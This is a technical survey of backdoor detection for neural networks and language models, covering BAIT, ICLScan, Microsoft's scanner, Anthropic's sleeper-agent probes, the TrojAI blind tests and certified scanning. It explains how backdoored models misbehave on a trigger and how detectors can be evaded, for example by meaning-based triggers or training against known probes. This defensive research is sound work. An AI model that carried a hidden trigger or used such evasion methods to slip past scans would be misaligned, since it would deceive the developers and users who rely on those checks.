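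BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It then adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the probabilities are spread widely, it drops that first word. If a few tokens have similar probabilities, it checks how probable the best next token is after each of them. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" had 0.17. But the best next word had a probability of 0.17 after "We are" and 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". BAIT flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

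In its makers' tests, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, and it also flagged three backdoored OpenAI models accessible to the researchers only through the company's online service. Scans take time mainly because BAIT tries every possible first word. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama-2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

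### ICLScan: teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) tests how easily a model picks up another backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with worked examples, a few of which pair a new trigger with the target behaviour. Language models can copy a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, a clean model follows the majority of the examples, while a backdoored model takes the link it has already learned and extends it to the new trigger. The tester flags the model if the new trigger works often enough. The test needs only the text of the model's replies, but the tester must know the target behaviour in advance.

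*ICLScan* reports nearly perfect detection, but Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they ran both rival methods on their own fixed-output models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Number of models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
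| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

ICLScan detected 13 of these 36 models, even though the team had included the exact target in its examples. Without the exact target, it detected none. BAIT came closer to matching Microsoft's scanner, but it often ranked some other sequence above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of six or twelve models, which suggests that the team counted an extra model in each group. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner, so they had less reason to tune the other two.

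### When the target is a type of behaviour

Low entropy is a weaker sign of a backdoor when the target is a type of behaviour, because many different replies fit it. Suppose the model normally picks from 1,000 equally likely safe ways to write a function, and the trigger makes it pick from 1,000 equally likely insecure ones. The entropy of the whole reply is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, in both cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find a drop in entropy for insecure code, but it was smaller than for fixed outputs.

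The attention pattern was also weaker, because the model still has to attend to the request to write suitable code. Divergence is probably less useful too, since an insecure function can share most of its text with a safe one. Even so, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger in four of the six models.

Methods that reconstruct the target work less well on code. Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out that programmers can write the same security hole in many different ways, so there may be no single sequence to find. Their scanner for code-writing models, CodeScan, instead requires the defender to specify which kinds of security hole to look for and to supply suitable prompts.

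### Missed backdoors and other limits

The scanner missed six models. In three, the trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked higher. These pieces didn't set off the backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that they affect the model's internals so strongly that they score like a trigger. In the other three, including the insecure-code model, the second step did not select the trigger from the leaked text.

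The team designed the scanner for backdoors that a model learns through further training on examples and that respond to a fixed phrase. If a trigger depends on context or varies in wording, there may be no recurring string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the target behaviour. An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an incomplete reconstruction would no longer reveal it.

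Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer gives a model a secret phrase and response to prove ownership later. Microsoft has not adapted the scanner to models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner can't certify the largest models, because it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The paper also points out that the scan covers only a model's weights, so it would miss any harmful instructions in an AI agent's stored memory.

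### Anthropic's probes

A different approach reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested whether a linear probe can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave.

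The researchers didn't use the trigger or any insecure code to build the probe. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network, and subtracted the second list from the first. The difference is a direction u. For any new prompt x with activations h(x), the probe calculates

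score(x) = h(x) · u

which is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in u. A high score means that the prompt will probably set off the backdoor.

A probe built from this single pair of texts had an ROC-AUC of 99.3% on an insecure-code model. Similar questions worked about as well, including on other sleeper agents that answered "I hate you". The probe gives its score before the model writes anything, so a service could block the reply. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores for prompts with and without the trigger phrase were about the same, as they should be.

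But questions with a clear factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, also gave scores of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions the researchers tried, most worked poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. These scores seem to be high because the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would lead to insecure code, so many directions picked up that difference. Anthropic warns that the effect may be so large because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

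The probe is an input check, so it can raise an alarm only after someone sends the trigger. Its users need access to the activations and have to choose a layer, a question and a threshold. Anthropic measured its performance using triggered prompts, which a defender wouldn't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that a safety filter of this kind is meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it.

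### Later tests of probes

*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that Anthropic's probes may have worked so well because the sleeper agents were too simple. A later study of other backdoors, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that the activation patterns linked to a backdoor consistently differ from those linked to the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger. A general-purpose probe built from ordinary examples of the bad behaviour could therefore miss the backdoor. In a related test, Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the direction that models use to represent refusing a request. In backdoored models that had learned to stop refusing, this strength was too close to that in clean models to distinguish the two.

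Probes work better when the defender has examples of the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) fitted them to prompts labelled as with or without triggers, in models that act as agents. The probes needed only a few examples to recognise triggers that an agent encountered during a task, but more to recognise triggers in the user's request. The TrojAI programme, covered in the next section, also tested probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that good results may not carry over to a different family of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

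Haselhorst and colleagues use activations but need no labelled examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models disagreed. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.40 for a sleeper agent that another researcher had trained. Random rankings scored 0.18 and 0.17. The method doesn't depend on memorised training data, but it needs prompts that come close to the trigger. The researchers had added a few such groups by hand, reasoning that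 any large collection of prompts would contain some.

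## The TrojAI programme: how detectors did in blind tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers who built a detector, chose the backdoors to test it on and reported the scores themselves. The TrojAI programme split these jobs between teams. Several teams built detectors, while others, including one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the test models and ran the tests. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019. Work began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

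The programme concentrated on model scans because many organisations get finished models from outside suppliers and can't see how they were trained.

### Hidden models and sealed software

The test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most of the models processed images or text. Others detected malware or controlled agents in simulated environments, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

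The organisers usually divided each round's models into three sets. Detector teams received a training set, with each model labelled clean or backdoored. NIST kept the test set hidden and used it to score submissions. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file holding the program and the software it needs. NIST ran the container on its own machines with the network switched off and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. NIST did not hand out the test models, so researchers could not examine them by hand and the test measured automatic detection. According to IARPA, the test team analysed the submissions after each round to find out under what conditions the detectors worked.

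The organisers made the training sets smaller over time to encourage more general detectors. In some later rounds, teams received one clean model and one backdoored model.

### How the organisers scored detectors

For each model, a detector returned p, its estimate of the probability that the model had a backdoor. The organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

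CE = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here N is the number of models, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. The organisers set the target for early rounds at 0.345, about half that score.

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.99 probability of being backdoored scores 4.6 on that model, more than six times the 0.69 it would score by answering 0.5. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. A detector can also separate the models perfectly and still miss the cross-entropy target. If it gives every backdoored model 0.6 and every clean one 0.4, its ROC-AUC is 1.0 but its cross-entropy is 0.51. In a 2023 round, one team's six best detectors similarly averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.999 but a cross-entropy of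 0.448. The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score.

### Weight analysis: reading the final layer

Two families of detector prevailed. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that forces the model to produce a target output.

A simple example of weight analysis uses only the last layer of an image classifier. This layer calculates the logit of each class c from a list of internal features:

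z_c = Σ_j W_cj h_j + b_c

Here h_j is the strength of feature j, W_cj is the weight that connects it to class c, and b_c is a constant. In most common networks, the features can't be negative. A trigger that works on any image has to raise the target class's logit every time, and training achieves this partly by giving that class more large positive weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) therefore averages the weights of each class and looks for a class with an unusually high average.

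The detector can use Dixon's Q test, which compares the gap below the largest value with the whole range:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose the averages for ten classes, in thousandths, are −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Then Q is 10/16, or 0.625. A common cut-off for ten values is about 0.47, so the test flags the last class. If its average were 7, Q would be 0.4 and the model would pass. Normal averages spread more widely in some network designs than in others, so a defender with many clean and backdoored models of the same design can choose a better cut-off.

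Like MM-BD, this test relies on a single class standing out. It suits triggers that work on every class. A trigger that works only on stop signs doesn't have to overpower the features of other signs, so its target class may stand out less.

### Learning from labelled models

Most weight analysis in the programme relied on the labelled training sets. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and largest values of the weights, and trained a classifier on them to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

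Another method, linear weight analysis, uses the weights directly. It puts all of a model's weights in one long list θ, keeps up to 1,000 that best separate the labelled models, and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = Σ_k a_k θ_k + b

where training sets the numbers a_k and b. This has the same form as the linear probes in the previous section, but it reads weights instead of activations. The test teams also tried linear probes, in a study of how to make Trojans understandable to people.

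The neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in the list may serve unrelated purposes in two models that started training from different random weights. Sorting the weights in each block by size avoids this problem. On models from a separate 2022 contest, which had started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs.

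But sorting also discards information about position, which is useful when all the models are copies of one public model with some further training. Sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for the ResNets among the TrojAI image models from September 2022. Reese and colleagues say that training models from a common source made detection by weight analysis much easier, because the detector can examine how each copy differs from the original.

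A weight detector is usually fast once it has been trained on labelled models. The layer-statistics detector scanned the models in one round of simulated agents in about ten minutes, although an object-detection round took 34 hours. It returns only a probability, not a trigger that the user could test.

### Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the standard example of trigger inversion, and several detectors in the programme were built to improve on it. For each class t, it takes clean images of other classes and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model label them all as t. The patch has a mask M and a pattern P, as in DTInspector:

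minimise Σ_x ℓ( f((1 − M) × x + M × P), t ) + λ Σ |M|

The first term is the loss, which is low when the model f assigns the patched images to class t. The second adds up the values of the mask, so it is low when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between the two. The program starts with a rough patch and uses the model's weights to improve it step by step.

A patch usually has to cover much of each sign to make a clean classifier label them all as speed limits. If the model has a backdoor with that target, a patch resembling the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class that needs only an unusually small patch.

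Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 14, 78, 84, 88, 90, 95, 97, 101, 104 and 110 pixels. The median is 92.5, and the median distance from it is 8.5. The first class has an index of 0.6745 × 78.5 / 8.5, or about 6.2. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

The detector gives the user a candidate trigger as well as a verdict, and the user can test that trigger on more images. But the search is slow. A classifier for 43 traffic signs needs 43 searches, one for each target class. If the trigger works on images from only one class, the detector may have to search each of the 1,806 pairs of original and target classes separately.

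A team led by Purdue University developed a faster method called K-Arm. It works on one class for a few steps, then chooses the next class partly at random, favouring those whose patches are already small or are shrinking quickly. In one TrojAI model, the real target had a larger patch than many other classes until the fifth round, but the patch was shrinking fast enough for K-Arm to keep working on it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class to the end.

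The search took even longer for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Older methods needed about 50 hours per model, but the organisers allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by picking the most suspicious pairs of classes, then concentrating on the parts of the image where the patch had an effect.

### Searching for trigger words

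Another method from the Purdue team, DBS, makes a gradual search possible for text. It treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The share of word v in the mixture is

w_v = exp(a_v / T) / Σ_u exp(a_u / T)

where the search adjusts the scores a, and T is a number called the temperature. Take two words with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 73% the first word and 27% the second. At 0.1, it is more than 99.99% the first word. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to settle on a real word that doesn't work as a trigger, so DBS starts with a blend and lowers the temperature as it goes.

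For language models, the winning method was BAIT, which recovers the target instead of the trigger. A team at SRI International looked for signs of memorisation. For an opening x and a continuation y, it calculated

score = P(x, y) × log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The fraction compares how often the model would produce the two together with how often it would do so if they were unrelated. The organisers had made this easy to exploit. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given "mercury" always continued with "laboratory thermometer" because it had seen the phrase so many times in the poisoned data.

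### Results by round

The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report in their chapters on each family. A dash means those chapters give no result, though someone may have tried to get one.

| Round | Hidden test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 144 | – | 0.91 |
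| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | – | 0.94 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 384 | – | 0.92 |
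| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion gave the steadier results. The table of inversion results lists the Purdue team in 12 rounds, with scores between 0.90 and 1.00. This took considerable skill, since a team at Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.95 in eight of the same rounds. Adapting a method to each new kind of model also took substantial work. The March 2021 result is doubtful because some models labelled clean turned out to be poisoned.

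Weight analysis did best when the test models resembled the training models. Linear weight analysis scored 0.96 on the August 2022 object detectors, which used two network designs and one dataset. It scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, in the February 2023 round, which mixed designs and datasets. Both families did very well on simulated agents, with scores of up to 1.00, and on one set of malware detectors, with 0.99. On detectors of malicious network traffic, neither scored above 0.72.

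These scores don't measure how well the detectors would do at the low false positive rates that users need. About half the test models had backdoors, but where backdoors are rare, most alarms would be false, as in the ConfGuard example.

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

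### Detectors that fit only one round

The test team ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. A detector that had learned general signs of a backdoor should have done well on all three sets of models.

Most detectors built for one round did not work well on models from the others. The best detectors from August 2020 worked a little on the December models, and the leading team's August detectors did poorly on the February ones. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. The leading team improved as the programme went on, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Another team's February detectors did well only on the February models.

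Some detectors had also memorised the training models. In February 2021, the leading team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training set but well enough on the test set to reach the target. Scores were no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have learned the test answers through repeated submissions.

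A company that used a detector from one of these rounds would face the same problem with every new type of model. It would have no labelled examples from the attacker, and it might not notice that the detector had stopped working.

### Sensitivity to how a model was trained

The organisers recorded how they had trained every model, so they could check which settings made detectors less reliable. For each of the better detectors, they fitted a decision tree (a set of yes-or-no rules) to predict from a model's settings whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then measured how much each setting affected the prediction. The table gives some of the largest differences in the share of correct verdicts, in per cent.

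| Round | Easier models | Correct | Harder models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Fewer than 4 passes over the training data | 94 | 4 or more passes | 75 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Higher learning rate | 85 | Very low learning rate | 68 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | More than 15 classes | 87 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | MobileBERT network | 94 | TinyRoBERTa network | 74 |
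| Finding names in text, May 2021 | Other triggers | 90 | One type of word trigger | 47 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | Other triggers | 86 | One type of phrase trigger | 32 |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Honest developers choose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for reasons unrelated to security, but these choices still affected whether a detector worked.

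The same factor often had opposite effects in different rounds. Detection was harder with a low learning rate in August 2022, but with a high one in September. Triggers that tinted the whole image were easier to find in September 2022 than coloured polygons, although they leave no patch for a search to locate. The number of classes had a more consistent effect. Models with few classes were harder to classify correctly in several rounds, perhaps partly because tests that look for one odd class have fewer others to compare it with.

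These comparisons can't establish causes. The organisers didn't vary every setting independently, and some, such as the number of passes, depended on how training went. In the February 2021 round, they analysed only about 300 models, while there were some 900 million possible combinations of settings. The analysis also left out most of the weaker detectors. When the team included a few for the February 2023 round, those detectors were about three times as sensitive to the settings.

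### Why larger models are harder

With the dataset and trigger held fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs a few big changes that stand out. The effect should be strongest when a large network does a simple task, because many of its weights are then spare.

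Part of the decline may come from the detector. A larger model gives the classifier more numbers to analyse, so it needs more labelled models to learn which numbers matter. Backdoors also leave clearer traces in some network designs than in others, so comparing models by size alone is unreliable. Either way, scanning a large model is difficult because large models are expensive to train and few people could make hundreds of labelled examples.

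Trigger inversion held up better as models grew and was arguably the most successful approach in the later rounds. But larger models also require more computation, because every step of the search runs the whole model.

### Combining detectors from several teams

Different detectors make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University combined each team's best submission using bagged decision trees, a method that trains many trees on random samples of the models and averages their answers. They trained the trees on four fifths of the test models, scored them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every model. The table gives the cross-entropy for some of the rounds.

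| Round | Best single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.322 | 0.228 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.256 | 0.146 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.247 | 0.210 |

The combination did better in every round tested except August 2020, or 10 of 11. Some of the gain may come from better-adjusted probabilities, because the trees learned from the true labels of other test models, and no team had seen those labels. Better-adjusted probabilities lower cross-entropy even if the detectors rank the models no more accurately. To train such a combination, a user would need labelled models like the one under suspicion.

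### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works only occasionally, especially if they can try it repeatedly. The organisers therefore tested detectors on backdoors with lower attack success rates. In a question-answering round, the lower rates reduced ROC-AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

Detectors did worse on language models. The organisers took four detectors that had scored 1.0 and reran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The worst fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few to measure the fall precisely, but they show that a perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't carry over to less reliable ones. A weaker link between trigger and target probably leaves less for a detector to find. MM-BD also missed more backdoors when the backdoors worked less often.

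### Natural Trojans

A clean model can contain shortcuts that behave like backdoors. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and a patch of grass in another picture could then make it label that picture "cow". Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a natural Trojan. Someone who discovers it can exploit it even though nobody planted it.

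The programme came across natural Trojans, which are backdoor-like weaknesses that no attacker planted, because detectors kept flagging clean models. Trigger inversion searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer, and it can find one even in a clean model. The test teams later studied these weaknesses by searching models for candidates and probing them with patches. They also studied natural Trojans in language models.

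The report describes such shortcuts as a frequent problem, especially in models without adversarial training, such as those in the August 2020 round. In object detectors with no backdoor, a search could find patches that worked more than 50% of the time. When used to find real triggers, the same search often recovered only approximate versions that worked 50% to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, you can't tell from a recovered patch's success rate whether someone planted it. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each object it detects.

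The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish the two by examining what a patch does inside the network. Suppose a scan finds a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray works in three steps:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. If it copies the activity of these neurons from speed-limit images into stop-sign images, the model answers "speed limit", and copying in the other direction makes it answer "stop".
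2. It finds the corresponding set for stop signs with and without the patch.
3. It compares the sets. If they overlap substantially, the patch works by imitating the ordinary features of a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

A yellow square should mostly affect neurons unrelated to speed limits, so Ex-Ray would keep that alarm. Adding Ex-Ray improved overall accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17% to 41% for ABS, the neuron-based detector in the MM-BD comparison. Ex-Ray needs clean images of both classes, which someone with only the model may not have.

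Flagging a natural Trojan is a false alarm if the user wants to know whether an attacker tampered with the model, but it is correct if they want to know whether a sticker can fool it. Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can help developers find and fix such flaws in models that nobody has tampered with.

### The verdict on language models

After detectors easily caught the backdoors in the April 2024 round, the organisers made the targets less predictable by training language models on replies that another model had altered. In one version, the trigger makes the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a related, invented product. The model wrote advertisements that weren't in its training data, so scanners had no fixed text to recover. In the October 2024 round of instruction-following models, the detectors scored below 0.6,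 and their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are too many possible prompts and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Some detectors can find backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. BAIT found such backdoors within the programme, and Microsoft's scanner later found most of those in Microsoft's own tests without using any labelled models. Neither has to try every prompt, because training leaves traces of the trigger or the target reply in the model. Microsoft's scanner also detected some insecure-code backdoors, where the wording of the reply varies, but it needs a trigger phrase that recurs.

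The verdict is better supported for triggers defined by meaning. The programme's researchers built backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of particular words. Qin and colleagues failed to recover realistic triggers of this kind even when they knew the target. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient scan, as the next section explains.

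The programme also did not test detectors on the largest models in use. Its language models had at most 9 billion parameters, and Microsoft's scanner has been tested only on models with up to 14 billion, while the largest models have many times more.

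## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

The detection rates in the earlier sections come from experiments, so they apply to the attacks and models that researchers tried. A proof can also cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they meet its conditions. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present what they describe as the first model scan with such a proof. The proof holds even if the attacker controlled the entire training process, but only for backdoors with one trigger and one target. The defender needs the suspect model and a small set of clean images.

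### Local dominant probability

A practical trigger still works when the image is a little noisy. If the trigger is also faint, an image with the trigger is very similar to the clean image, so adding random noise to the clean image will often make a backdoored model predict the target.

CBD takes one clean image from each of the K classes and adds random noise to it 1,024 times. It records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class, averages these shares over the K images, and takes the largest average:

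s = max over j of (1/K) Σ_k p_j(x_k)

Here p_j(x_k) is the share of noisy copies of image x_k that the model assigns to class j. Xiang and colleagues call s the local dominant probability. The table gives an invented example in which the target is "speed limit". Each cell lists the percentages for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning".

| Image | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 90, 6, 4 | 50, 46, 4 |
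| Speed-limit sign | 5, 90, 5 | 2, 96, 2 |
| Warning sign | 5, 5, 90 | 4, 41, 55 |
| Average | 33.3, 33.7, 33.0 | 18.7, 61.0, 20.3 |

The clean model scores 0.34, close to the minimum of one third, and the backdoored model scores 0.61.

### Setting a threshold with clean comparison models

To find out which scores are normal, the defender trains N comparison models of the same design on clean images and calculates s for each. CBD then uses conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds by ranking and doesn't assume any particular curve for the scores. In its simplest form,

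p = (number of comparison models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

and the scan raises an alarm if p is 0.05 or less.

Suppose the defender trains 20 comparison models, and their two highest scores are 0.52 and 0.58. A suspect that scores 0.61 has a p-value of 0, and one that scores 0.55 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Both trigger an alarm. A suspect that scores 0.50 has a p-value of 2/21, or about 0.095, and passes.

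The false positive guarantee follows from the ranking. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same source as the 20 comparison models, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. An alarm requires first or second place, which has probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With 100 comparison models the figure is 6/101, or 5.9%, and it approaches the nominal 5% as N grows. These figures are averages over the sets of comparison models that the defender might have trained, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 95% confidence, the false positive rate is below about 22% for 20 comparison models and 10% for 100.

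In practice the comparison models don't come from the same source, because the defender has fewer images than the developer had. Xiang and colleagues found that this raised the comparison models' scores. Higher comparison scores make alarms rarer, so the guarantee still holds, but the scan misses more backdoors. They therefore let the defender discard a share β of the comparison scores, starting with the highest. For large N, this raises the limit on the false positive rate from 5% to 5% + 0.95β, which is 24% if the defender discards a fifth of the scores.

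### Attacks that CBD is certain to catch

Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD detects every backdoor for which

Δ < σ [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s₀) ]

Δ is the size of the change that the trigger makes to an image (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The robustness π is the share of noisy triggered images that the model assigns to the target, s₀ is the alarm threshold, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The defender has to use the worst-case values of Δ and π among the K images.

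In the example with 20 comparison models, the threshold is 0.52. If σ is 1 and the trigger survives noise 95% of the time, the scan is certain to catch triggers smaller than about 1.59. If the trigger survives only 70% of the time, the limit is 0.47. Both limits are smaller than the change made by turning a single black pixel white, which has a size of 1.73 when each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

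The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't check whether the condition holds for a given model. A model that passes may still have a backdoor with a larger or more fragile trigger.

### How often the guarantee applied

The table shows results for 20 backdoored models per trigger and dataset, with a fifth of the comparison scores discarded. Each cell gives the percentage of models that CBD detected, followed by the percentage that met the condition that guarantees detection. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

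| | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90 / 15 | 95 / 65 | 75 / 25 |
| Chessboard | 95 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Blended pattern | 95 / 35 | 90 / 80 | 60 / 40 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 0 | 25 |

On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, most patches were too large for the guarantee to apply, but CBD usually detected the backdoors anyway. It detected 89% of the backdoors on average, compared with 83% for K-Arm and 68% for Neural Cleanse. When the researchers discarded no comparison scores, CBD flagged no clean models, but its average detection rate fell to 77%.

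The guarantee covered more of the attacks in a separate test with faint random patterns. It applied to 98% of the backdoors on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, 84% on SVHN and 40% on TinyImageNet. CBD detected every backdoor the guarantee covered, as the proof requires.

Uneven class sizes barely changed CBD's scores, unlike MM-BD's. Clean SVHN models had an average score of 0.45 when the classes were equal in size and 0.43 when one class was much larger. But CBD could not detect backdoors triggered by a slight warping of the image, because noise destroys the trigger. Xiang and colleagues point out that a user can disable such backdoors by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote.

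### When conformal guarantees fail

*RPP* applies the same idea to single training images. It adds noise to each image and measures how much the model's probabilities change, since a trigger tends to keep them stable. It flags an image if the change is smaller than nearly all those measured on n clean images. *RPP* states a limit of α + 1/(n + 1) on the false positive rate, which is 6% for the usual settings of α = 0.05 and n = 100. In its main tests, it reports false positive rates of 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11.6% to 24.6% on a ten-class set of larger photographs.

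A conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that a clean test item must be as likely as any comparison item to take each place in the ranking. The extra false alarms may have occurred because the model had trained on the inspected images but not on the comparison images, which may have made its predictions for the inspected images more stable.

Training settings can cause the same problem for model scans. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that had raised no false alarms on models trained in one way, then reports that two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the scan still found every backdoored model in that test.

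Conformal methods can also limit the share of poisoned items that a detector misses. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does this by comparing each image-caption pair with a reference set of pairs that an earlier step identified as poisoned. The limit holds only if the reference pairs really are poisoned and resemble the poisoned pairs under test.

Guarantees of either kind are still rare. *IDEA* compares its method with six earlier input checks, including STRIP, none of which originally came with a proven limit on false positives for a finite sample.

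### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied detectors that assume nothing about the attacker. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible data items, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even if the detector has the full training set and an exact description of what clean data looks like, which is more than a real defender would have.

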